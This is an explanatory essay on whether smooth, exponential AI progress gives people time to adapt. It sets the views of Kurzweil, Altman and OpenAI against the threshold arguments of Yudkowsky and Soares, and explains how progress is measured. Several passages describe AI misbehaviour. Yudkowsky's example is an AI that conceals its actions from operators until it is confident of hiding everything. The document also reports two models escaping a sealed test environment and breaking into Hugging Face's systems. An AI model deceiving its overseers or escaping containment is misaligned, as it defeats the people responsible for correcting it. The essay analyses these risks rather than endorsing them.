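# Smooth exponential progress as a reason for calm about AI, and the case against relying on it

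## What smooth, exponential and discontinuous progress mean

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that technology advances along a long exponential arc and that "it's one smooth curve". Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, expected living through this progress to feel manageable. AI developers, forecasters and critics disagree about whether a smooth curve supports that expectation, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

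Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do practically all intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at practically all such work. Takeoff is the progress to AGI and then to superintelligence, though writers differ on where it begins.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period. Let f0 be its value at the start and d its doubling time, the time that it takes to double. Its value after a time t is then

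f(t) = f0 · 2^(t/d)

Suppose that some measure starts at 1 and doubles every six months.

| Years | Value | Gain over the past year | Logarithm of the value (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 48 | 6 |
| 4 | 256 | 192 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 768 | 10 |

The value climbs ever more steeply, while its base-2 logarithm rises by two every year. In general, log2 f(t) = log2 f0 + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. Charts of AI progress therefore often use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. On such a chart, exponential growth is a straight line and a change in the growth rate is a bend.

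An exponential curve has no particular point at which it starts to shoot up. For any year in the table, the value is four times as high one year later and a quarter as high one year earlier. On an ordinary scale, the curve therefore looks steep ahead and flat behind from every position on it. Although the growth factor stays constant, the yearly gain rises from 3 units in the first year to 768 in the fifth.

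Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% interest grow exponentially but take about 35 years to double. On a logarithmic chart, they form a straight line, just like the measure in the table.

### Continuous, discontinuous and slow

The usual definition of a discontinuity comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about the future of AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level extrapolated from past progress. Progress is continuous when each new result lies near the extrapolated trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement.

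AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress at once shows no discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years moderate and one of more than a hundred years large.

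On an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings. If the trend doubles every d years, a result k times as high as the last one represents d · log2 k years of progress. Suppose the measure that doubles every six months gets a new system half a year after the last one, and it scores sixteen times as high. Those four doublings represent two years of progress in half a year, which is a discontinuity of a year and a half. A ten-year discontinuity on this trend would require a result about a million times above expectation. On a trend that doubles every 35 years, a result 22% above expectation would be enough. The ten-year threshold is therefore much harder to reach in fast-moving fields, and a finding that AI has shown no ten-year discontinuity would be compatible with leaps that everyone noticed.

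Computer chess is a modest real example of discontinuous progress. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and its record rating rose fairly evenly for decades. AI Impacts at first identified a jump in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress at the previous rate. Its later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), puts the jump in 2008 and at four years. Part of the jump seems to have come from a change in the testing, since AI Impacts found that the association had introduced faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program.

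The size of a jump depends on judgement, as the two chess figures suggest, because somebody has to decide whether the past trend was linear or exponential and when it began. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. The tonnage has eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years' progress when measured against linear or exponential trends, but none of more than ten years when measured against a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate keeps rising. AI Impacts therefore reserves the word "robust" for jumps that clearly depart from a well-established trend, and it does not measure a jump unless there are at least two earlier data points.

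When a measure starts at zero, the size of its first jump is undefined, because the calculation divides by the past rate of progress, which is also zero. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which went from none to one on the first day of production, a jump of infinitely many years of progress. It treats such cases separately, because every measure that starts at zero makes a jump like this when it first rises. It also expects any important novelty to show up on an older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The problem can arise in AI when a new test is so hard that every existing system scores zero. When a system first solves a few of the problems, there is no earlier trend to compare its score with.

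None of these definitions specifies how fast the trend is. Progress is slow when people have time to notice and respond to one change before the next of similar size arrives, and fast when they do not, so slowness depends on human institutions as well as on the technology. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* aims to distinguish two forecasts that people often confuse, that takeoff will be discontinuous and that it will be fast but continuous. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* addresses the same confusion. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, but gives only its author's views. It says people commonly misread "continuous" as "slow and gradual", when the word only means that the future is consistent with the line one would have drawn from past data. Centuries of change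 within a few years could fit that definition if the past trend already pointed to it.

### What the smoothness belongs to

Someone who calls AI progress smooth may be talking about scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a marking scheme. They may also mean general capability, the broad underlying ability that shows across many tests. Others mean effects on the world, such as changes in employment or the pace of scientific discovery, or danger, meaning how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be. Evidence that one of these changes smoothly does not show that the others do.

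Suppose the boatbuilders on a coast race their boats in a harbour every year, and the winning speed rises by the same small amount each time. One year a builder fits a deep keel, and boats can suddenly hold a course on the open sea. The harbour is calm, so the winning speed that year rises only by the usual amount. From then on, the boats' range at sea grows by ten kilometres a year. The nearest inhabited island is 95 kilometres away, so trade with it begins only in the tenth year. Trade then grows by a few more voyages each season, until one ship brings a disease to which the islanders have no immunity.

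The harbour speeds stand for the benchmark score, the range at sea for the capability, the trade for the effect and the epidemic for the danger. At each step a smooth series sits next to an abrupt one. The island comes from AI Impacts, which uses it to show how steady improvement in boats can still lead to a threshold, a value at which a small further change makes a large difference to the outcome. On the last step, AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* says that AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this is less likely than a takeover that involves one.

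Sometimes a technology jumps ahead while the things people care about stay on trend. AI Impacts suggests an economic reason for this. When developers can see that an advance would bring an outsized gain, they spend more to reach it, until the cost offsets much of the gain. Its best example is nuclear weapons, which released so much more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives that AI Impacts equates the jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They were not clearly better value for money, though the evidence on cost is weak. AI Impacts presents the argument as theoretical and does not know how well history supports it.

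### How the time horizon and the capability index are built

Two measures dominate the discussion of AI trends, and both are attempts to get from scores to capability. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses the ability of an AI system as a length of task, counted in the time that a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, from single steps of about a second to projects of up to thirty hours. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length t of the task. Each AI system then made about eight attempts at every task, and the researchers recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted, for each system, the curve

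p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. The researchers then plotted the logarithm of h against each system's release date, and the slope of the best straight line gave the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates play no part in estimating h, so the method does not build exponential growth into the horizons.

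A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours; the AI system usually finishes them much faster. It also does not mean that the system can do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that, unlike much real work, they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

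The method also needs tasks that the best systems still fail. Without them, METR cannot put an upper bound on what a system can do (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as systems neared the top of the task suite. Its November revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

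Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from the results of many existing benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since almost every system fails it at first and almost every system passes it later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this with a technique from educational testing that allows comparison of pupils who sat different exams. Two AI models may have no test in common, but if other models have taken both sets of tests, their results show how the difficulties compare. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

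expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A statistical fit estimates all three from the scores alone, without release dates or computing power. C is the index. Its scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by placing two well-known models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5, at 130 and 150. The slopes matter for any talk of jumps. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same gain looks gentle on one test and dramatic on the other. The whole construction assumes that a single number can represent capability. Ho and colleagues concede that it cannot do so cleanly, and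 chose it for simplicity.

A straight line means different things on the two measures. The time horizon grows exponentially when its logarithm rises steadily. A steady rise on the index is a constant number of points a year, and Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that other things of interest need not be linear in those points. When Epoch launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. The same progress can therefore be linear on Epoch's chart and exponential in METR's hours, so the claim that AI progress is exponential is incomplete without a unit.

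Neither unit converts directly into effects on the world. A METR (2026) note on the limits of time horizons explains that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A system that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. Some tasks are not worth handing to an AI until its success rate passes 98%, far above the 50% used for METR's best-known figure.

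## The argument that smooth growth gives people time to adapt

Optimists argue that if each new AI system is only slightly better than the last, people can get used to it, find its faults and change their rules before the next one arrives. They are adding this claim to the data, since a chart of benchmark scores or time horizons doesn't show how people will cope as AI improves. The belief in smooth growth is older than this argument, and its best-known advocate did not think people would keep up with it.

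### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so better tools bring faster improvement. Success also attracts money and effort, which raises the growth rate itself. Every method eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to do so by 2019 at the latest. But he argued that engineers then turn to another method and growth continues.

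His main evidence is a set of 49 calculators and computers, from the mechanical devices of the 1890 American census to the personal computers of his own day. For each machine he worked out how many instructions per second a thousand dollars would buy. The trend continued across five successive technologies. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. On a logarithmic chart the points curve upwards, so this growth was smooth but faster than exponential.

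Kurzweil then extended the law to technology as a whole. He estimated that its rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for computing power per dollar, because progress in general has no unit of measurement and the result depends on which inventions one counts as milestones.

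Later optimists can take from the law a reason to expect a trend to outlive any single method. Kurzweil himself used it against complacency. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in *Wired* magazine about dangerous new technologies, and a Nobel laureate dismissed the worry on the ground that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil disagreed with Joy's remedy, which was to give up some technologies, but took his side on the timing. A hundred years of progress at the current rate, he answered, would take only twenty-five years. (A strict ten-year doubling gives about thirty, which leaves the point intact.)

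Kurzweil also offered an explanation for the laureate's mistake. An exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short period, and people get used to whatever pace of change they live with, so they expect that pace to continue. OpenAI and Altman would later treat this adaptability as an advantage, but Kurzweil saw it as the reason the future takes people by surprise.

Kurzweil illustrates this with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and so on, doubling each time. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about four billion grains, the yield of one large field. The emperor is only beginning to notice, and the second half ruins him. By Kurzweil's count, computer performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times between the Second World War and 2001, which put the world at about the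 middle of the board.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, adds a parable about waiting. The owner of a lake stays at home for months to make sure lily pads don't cover the water and kill his fish. The pads double every few days but still cover less than 1% of the lake, so he decides it is safe to go on holiday. He comes back a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish, because seven doublings have multiplied the pads by 128. Kurzweil placed his own time near the "knee of the curve", by which he meant the stage at which people start to notice an exponential trend. Where the knee appears on an exponential curve depends on the observer.

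Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He insists that growth remains finite and that the curve has no mathematical break there. But he expected it to look like a rupture to people with ordinary brains, and in the 2001 essay he wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control". He was cheerful about this because he expected people to merge with their machines and become much more intelligent. That offers little comfort to anyone who hopes that unaltered people and their institutions will have time to adjust.

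### OpenAI's continuous world

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) set out a policy meant to give people time to adapt. The company would release successively stronger systems and learn from each, an approach it calls iterative deployment. People would see the benefits and drawbacks, the economy would adjust, and governments could put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI preferred this to advance planning because, it said, most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. It wanted to avoid situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right.

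In that text, OpenAI described a gradual transition as a goal and did not promise that it would happen. It expected that AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably go fast in its final stages. It thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and said that developers might have to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments. It also said it would change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of releasing systems came to outweigh the benefits.

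Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described gradual progress as a fact about the world. The company says it used to imagine AGI as a sudden moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones. In such a "discontinuous world", developers can only practice for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers learn most about the next system from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

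OpenAI admits that much depends on whether progress is continuous or comes in a jump. People who expected continuous progress saw the release of ChatGPT as a chance to learn, while those who expected a jump saw it as a setback for safety. If progress is not continuous, the releases that OpenAI counts as safety work may only have sped up the race. The company says it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold. It also says that lessons from earlier models and training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones. This is a large concession, because its method depends on those lessons carrying over.

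Altman observes in *The Gentle Singularity* that people marvel when an AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that society will be rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before, and that people will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He expects small yearly changes to add up to a new social contract over decades. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes the same argument. It notes that daily life went on much as before when computers became able to hold a conversation that passes for human, a milestone people had discussed for decades. OpenAI expects daily life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia.

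### The argument in five steps

Put together, these texts suggest the following argument.

1. AI progress has been smooth.
2. It will stay smooth.
3. Each new system will therefore be a small step from the last.
4. Small steps give people time to notice problems, learn and adapt.
5. Strong precautions can therefore wait until a problem appears.

None of the authors holds all five.

| Step | Kurzweil | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Altman |
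|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Smooth so far | States it | Implies it | States it | States it |
| 2. Smooth in future | States it, with rising growth rates | Expects fast final stages | States it, but may be wrong | States it, with progress speeding up |
| 3. Small steps | Only mathematically | Aims for them | States it | States it |
| 4. Time to adapt | Denies it for unenhanced people | States it, if the transition is gradual | States it | States it |
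| 5. Precaution can wait | Does not say so | Rejects it | Rejects it | Does not say so |

OpenAI opposed the fifth step in both years. In 2023 it promised to act as if the risks were existential, meaning that they could threaten humanity's survival, and in 2025 it wrote that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. Altman says developers must first solve the alignment problem, which for him means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Only then should superintelligence become cheap and widely available. He calls society resilient and quick to adapt when describing this second stage, in which people already have AI that does what they want. His remark that the change will probably feel manageable comes earlier in the essay and does not include this condition, so it is easy to quote without mentioning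 alignment.

OpenAI comes nearest to the fifth step in a sentence of *AI progress and recommendations* that says most uses of AI at about the level of late 2025 should face minimal new regulatory burdens. But the same document calls the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic, raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down, and says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. It also describes two schools of thought without choosing between them. One expects AI to spread like earlier technologies and leave society a chance to adapt, and the other expects a speed humanity has not seen before.

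So the conclusion that smooth growth justifies a relaxed policy comes mainly from readers. The growth-minded newsletter *Faster, Please!* is sympathetic to the idea of a gentle transition, but its article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats Altman's essay as persuasion. The essay appeared soon after Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had warned of mass unemployment, and when polls showed that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively. On this reading, Altman makes radical change easier to accept by presenting it as inevitable but incremental. Less sympathetic readers took the essay as a request to be left alone by regulators.

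### Why every exponential looks vertical ahead and flat behind

Altman supports his calm with an observation about the curve: it always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards. He is right. The earlier table showed this for a measure that doubles every six months, and the same holds for any doubling time d, any date t and any length of time s:

f(t + s) / f(t) = 2^(s/d)

f(t − s) / f(t) = 2^(−s/d)

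A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If its value is 1 today, it rose by 7/8 over the past year and will rise by 7 over the next, eight times as much. A year from now, its value will be 8, and it will rise by 56 over the following year, again eight times the rise of the year before. In general, if the doubling time is d, the increase over the next span of length s is 2^(s/d) times the increase over the previous one, whatever the date. Over five years, the span that Altman asks his readers to look back on, a four-month doubling time would give fifteen doublings, so the value would have grown about 33,000-fold over the past five years and would do so again over the next five.

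The date t cancels out of both formulas, leaving only the doubling time. Someone on the curve therefore cannot tell by looking back or ahead whether they are near its beginning or close to some critical level. They can tell from the steepness how fast something is growing, but not what it is or what it will do.

Kurzweil's second example is the project to read the human genome. In the mid-1990s, halfway through the project, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome. But the amount of data was doubling every year, so the work was on schedule, he explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*. A quantity that keeps doubling is just under seven doublings from completion at 1%, and the lily pads were at almost the same point when the lake owner left for his holiday. The genome project succeeded and the fish in the lake died, yet an observer at the 1% mark would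 have seen the same past growth and projected the same future growth in both cases. The early spread of an epidemic follows the same curve. Since both helpful and harmful processes can grow exponentially, such growth is not evidence that AI is one of the helpful ones.

Altman's observation does support the modest claim that gradual change will probably feel less shocking than the same change overnight. But whether people can manage the change depends on what the systems do and how long it takes to respond, and the formulas include neither.

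Another difficulty is that Altman does not expect the doubling time to stay constant. AI already helps researchers build better AI, he writes, and if it lets them do a decade's work in a year, the rate of progress will be "quite different". If the doubling time shrinks, growth will be faster than the formulas predict. People who judge the next five years by how the last five felt will then underestimate how much will change, even if they allow for exponential growth.

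### What an uneventful past can show

Altman remarks in his essay that the world is much less weird than it seemingly should be so close to superintelligence. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a passage-by-passage response, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this is the calm before the storm, or simply "how exponentials work". The world would become strange only once superintelligence had been built. Some people defend Altman by pointing out that the singularity has not happened yet, so events have not confirmed that it will hit hard. Mowshowitz answers that this "doesn't bear on the question at all".

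A small calculation shows how far that is true. Suppose that one forecaster expects AI to remain manageable throughout. A second expects it to remain manageable until systems can outwit the people who supervise them, and to become disastrous after that. By Bayes' rule, the evidence so far changes the odds between the two views as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(calm so far | first view) / P(calm so far | second view)

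Both forecasters gave the calm a probability close to one, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged. A third forecaster thought that harm would rise in step with ability and gave years this quiet only a one-in-five chance. The calm multiplies the odds favoring either of the first two over her by about five. Zvi is therefore right about warnings that concern a later stage, which are the ones he has in mind, but his "at all" goes too far if it covers every pessimist, because a quiet record counts against anyone who predicted early disaster.

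The optimists' best reply is that people have adapted to AI as well as avoided disaster. At each stage so far, they have learned what the new systems were good for, found many of their faults and carried on with their lives, often after experts had predicted otherwise. A society that has repeatedly shown it can adapt may well do so again. The reply also exposes a weakness in the objection, because critics can say "the dangerous stage has not come yet" on any date, just as optimists can always appeal to the view from the curve. Critics therefore need to explain what makes the next stage different.

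Zvi argues that people in earlier technological revolutions moved into new work because machines were tools that did only some of the work. If AI can do everything people can, it will take the new jobs too. He points to chess, where humans beat computers at first, then lost to them. For a short time, a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone, until the human no longer added anything. In response to the claim that people can adapt to almost anything, he notes that nobody adapts to decapitation. Some changes kill people or take away the resources they would need to respond.

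He also disputes that people have adapted even to the AI they already have. He thinks most have picked the easiest uses and ignore the rest. OpenAI partly agrees, since *AI progress and recommendations* describes the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it as "immense". This weakens the best reply considerably. Much of the calm may be because few people have yet used some of AI's abilities, for good or harm. If so, society has been adapting to a version of AI well behind the newest one, and unused advances are accumulating.

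Optimists can also cite a longer historical record. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, surveys upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and concludes that none was a true singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each of them governable. He expects the same of AI's typical effects. But his list includes the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the continents after 1492. Both fit the pattern only if one looks at institutions over the long run. Old World diseases killed a large part of the population of the Americas, and those people did not adapt. Any list of past upheavals would also look survivable, because only survivors can write one. Makrehchi does not present this history as a reason to relax. He warns of extreme risks outside the historical range, and one of his tests for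 a real break is whether labour markets, schools and law adjust within years or buckle within months.

A related argument is that past predictions of doom have failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as technological catastrophes that people expected to end civilisation, none of which has done so. That history is a good reason to ask where a new prediction of catastrophe comes from and why it is popular, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. The article concedes that each prediction has to be assessed separately.

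### The argument in public debate

Some well-known researchers conclude from gradual progress that the great dangers are exaggerated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. In their summary, the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual, iterative development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, personal AI assistants to block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

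The researchers set LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence. Both agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. Their first basic disagreement is about whether abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and settling it would also resolve four of their other disagreements. But Yampolskiy would still have a case even if LeCun were right about gradual progress, because two disagreements would remain, about whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure and whether the long history of countermeasures applies to harms that leave no second chance.

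In the podcast, Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, about two thirds of the basic disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and only 19% were about present facts. Human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. However, guests on one podcast are hardly a fair sample of expert opinion.

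The optimistic mechanism that the researchers single out first, which ten speakers supported, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. These speakers are calm because they think superintelligence is far away, whereas Altman thinks it is close and is calm because he expects progress to be smooth. They sound alike when they call progress gradual, but a short doubling time would undermine the speakers' reason for calm without making Altman's curve any less smooth.

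On 25 July 2026 Altman told the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that it would be hugely positive for the world. Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object that the established meaning of "singularity" is machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and improves itself faster than people can predict or control. They argue that today's models cannot alter themselves while they run, and that humans still start every process that improves them. The first point is correct but does not fully answer Altman, who had described the self-improvement of 2025 as "larval" and had in mind AI that helps people build its successors.

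Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the executives who use the word "singularity" never define it. The lack of a definition is a particular problem for the idea of a gentle singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Kurzweil's version involves an unmistakable break. Altman's version begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so almost any new ability could be taken as a sign that it has started, even if nothing else has visibly changed, and a quiet week would not be evidence against it.

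Altman's essay opened with the claim that humanity was already past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same comparison in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He explains that travellers who fall into a black hole glide across the horizon and lose contact with the rest of the universe for ever, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before".

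## The argument that AI abilities will jump

Smooth test scores give people time to adapt only if each new AI system is also a small step from the last in what it can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think the optimistic argument fails here because they expect some of the most important abilities to arrive suddenly, even if the charts looked smooth beforehand. The dispute goes back to a 2008 blog debate, in which the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as industry had, and Yudkowsky expected a leap to superintelligence within hours or at most a few years. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) extended the case for gradual progress, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated that essay at length online.

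### Threshold effects

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view, METR's time horizons included. On the website of their book they compare it to nuclear fission (If Anyone Builds It, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*). A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases further neutrons, which may split other atoms in turn. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is below 1, a chain that begins with one neutron dies out, and on average its total size is

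1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

| k | Average number of neutrons in the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | No limit, until the fuel runs low or something stops it |

Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it. The neutrons are the same on both sides of this threshold, and they don't hit the atoms any harder above it. A small change in a familiar quantity has a huge effect because the quantity was near a critical value.

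The formula also gives gradualists some support. If an experimenter raises k from 0.90 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, the average chain grows from 10 to 11, 12.5, 14, 17, 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100, so the output visibly accelerates before the threshold. An experimenter who knew the formula could predict the threshold by plotting 1 divided by the total, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero there. Growth can still be slow after the threshold is crossed. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles only every 693 generations. A generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second in a bomb or a reactor, but if it lasted a month, one doubling would take 58 years.

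For AI to behave like the uranium, several things would have to be true. Some product of AI would have to help produce more of the same, and the usual candidate is AI that does AI research. Each improvement would have to lead to a larger one, when it might just as well lead to a smaller one and the process die out. The rounds of improvement would have to be short compared with the time people need to react, or each improvement would have to be much larger than the last. And the process would have to run for a while before any bottleneck, such as a shortage of computer chips, slowed it.

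The warning signs would also have to be hard to read. A physicist can calculate k, but nobody has a comparable formula for intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the argument that nobody can tell how far an AI is from its threshold, since nobody knows what carried human ancestors over theirs. This ignorance supports caution, but less strongly than evidence of a nearby threshold would, because it is equally compatible with thresholds that are far off or don't exist.

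AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a special reason. Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky called this false even for simple models of feedback, because a nuclear chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001. He agreed that there was a nearly critical nuclear pile before the first critical one in Chicago, but said it came one hour earlier. So both men expect a mediocre version, but they disagree about whether it will precede the great one by years or by something like a month or an hour. The fission formula can't be used to settle this, because the length of the gap depends on how quickly developers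 push AI through the critical range.

A threshold can also exist without any chain reaction. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten). Suppose an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but researchers can measure it only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same in both years, so historians who later find the right measure will see a smooth curve.

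In Yudkowsky's most worrying example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, since they would probably catch it. Once it is very sure it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason. Its ability to hide may have improved gradually, but its behaviour would change all at once, and the operators could have learned little from its harmless record up to that day.

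A gradualist could answer that this example assumes the AI can judge its own limits well. If companies run many systems that differ in judgement, some will probably overestimate how well they can hide and get caught, which would give people a warning. The example also assumes that the AI already has aims its operators would oppose, which is a separate claim. But it does show that ability can rise smoothly without a smooth rise in visible trouble.

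### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky and Soares think that intelligence has already crossed at least one threshold. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra engineering module that would explain why they can fly to the Moon. Human brains are wired somewhat differently and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main anatomical difference is that they are three or four times larger. They grew to that size in small steps, yet chimpanzees have nothing like a tenth of a space programme.

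Astral Codex Ten adds rhesus monkeys to the comparison. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second let a species take over the planet. On this view, most increases in the size of an AI model may bring ordinary improvements until one brings a jump in ability, without the earlier ones giving any warning.

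On this analogy, the jump would also be uncomfortably fast. Alexander says about seven million years separate chimpanzees and humans, out of some 500 million since complex animals became common. AI as a field dates from the mid-1950s, so the same share of its history is about one year. He rightly calls the comparison forced, since AI research need not follow the same proportions as evolution.

AI models can grow by a factor of three or four in less than a year. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and *If Anyone Builds It* cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, about a thousandfold growth in four years. At that rate, model size quadruples every nine or ten months.

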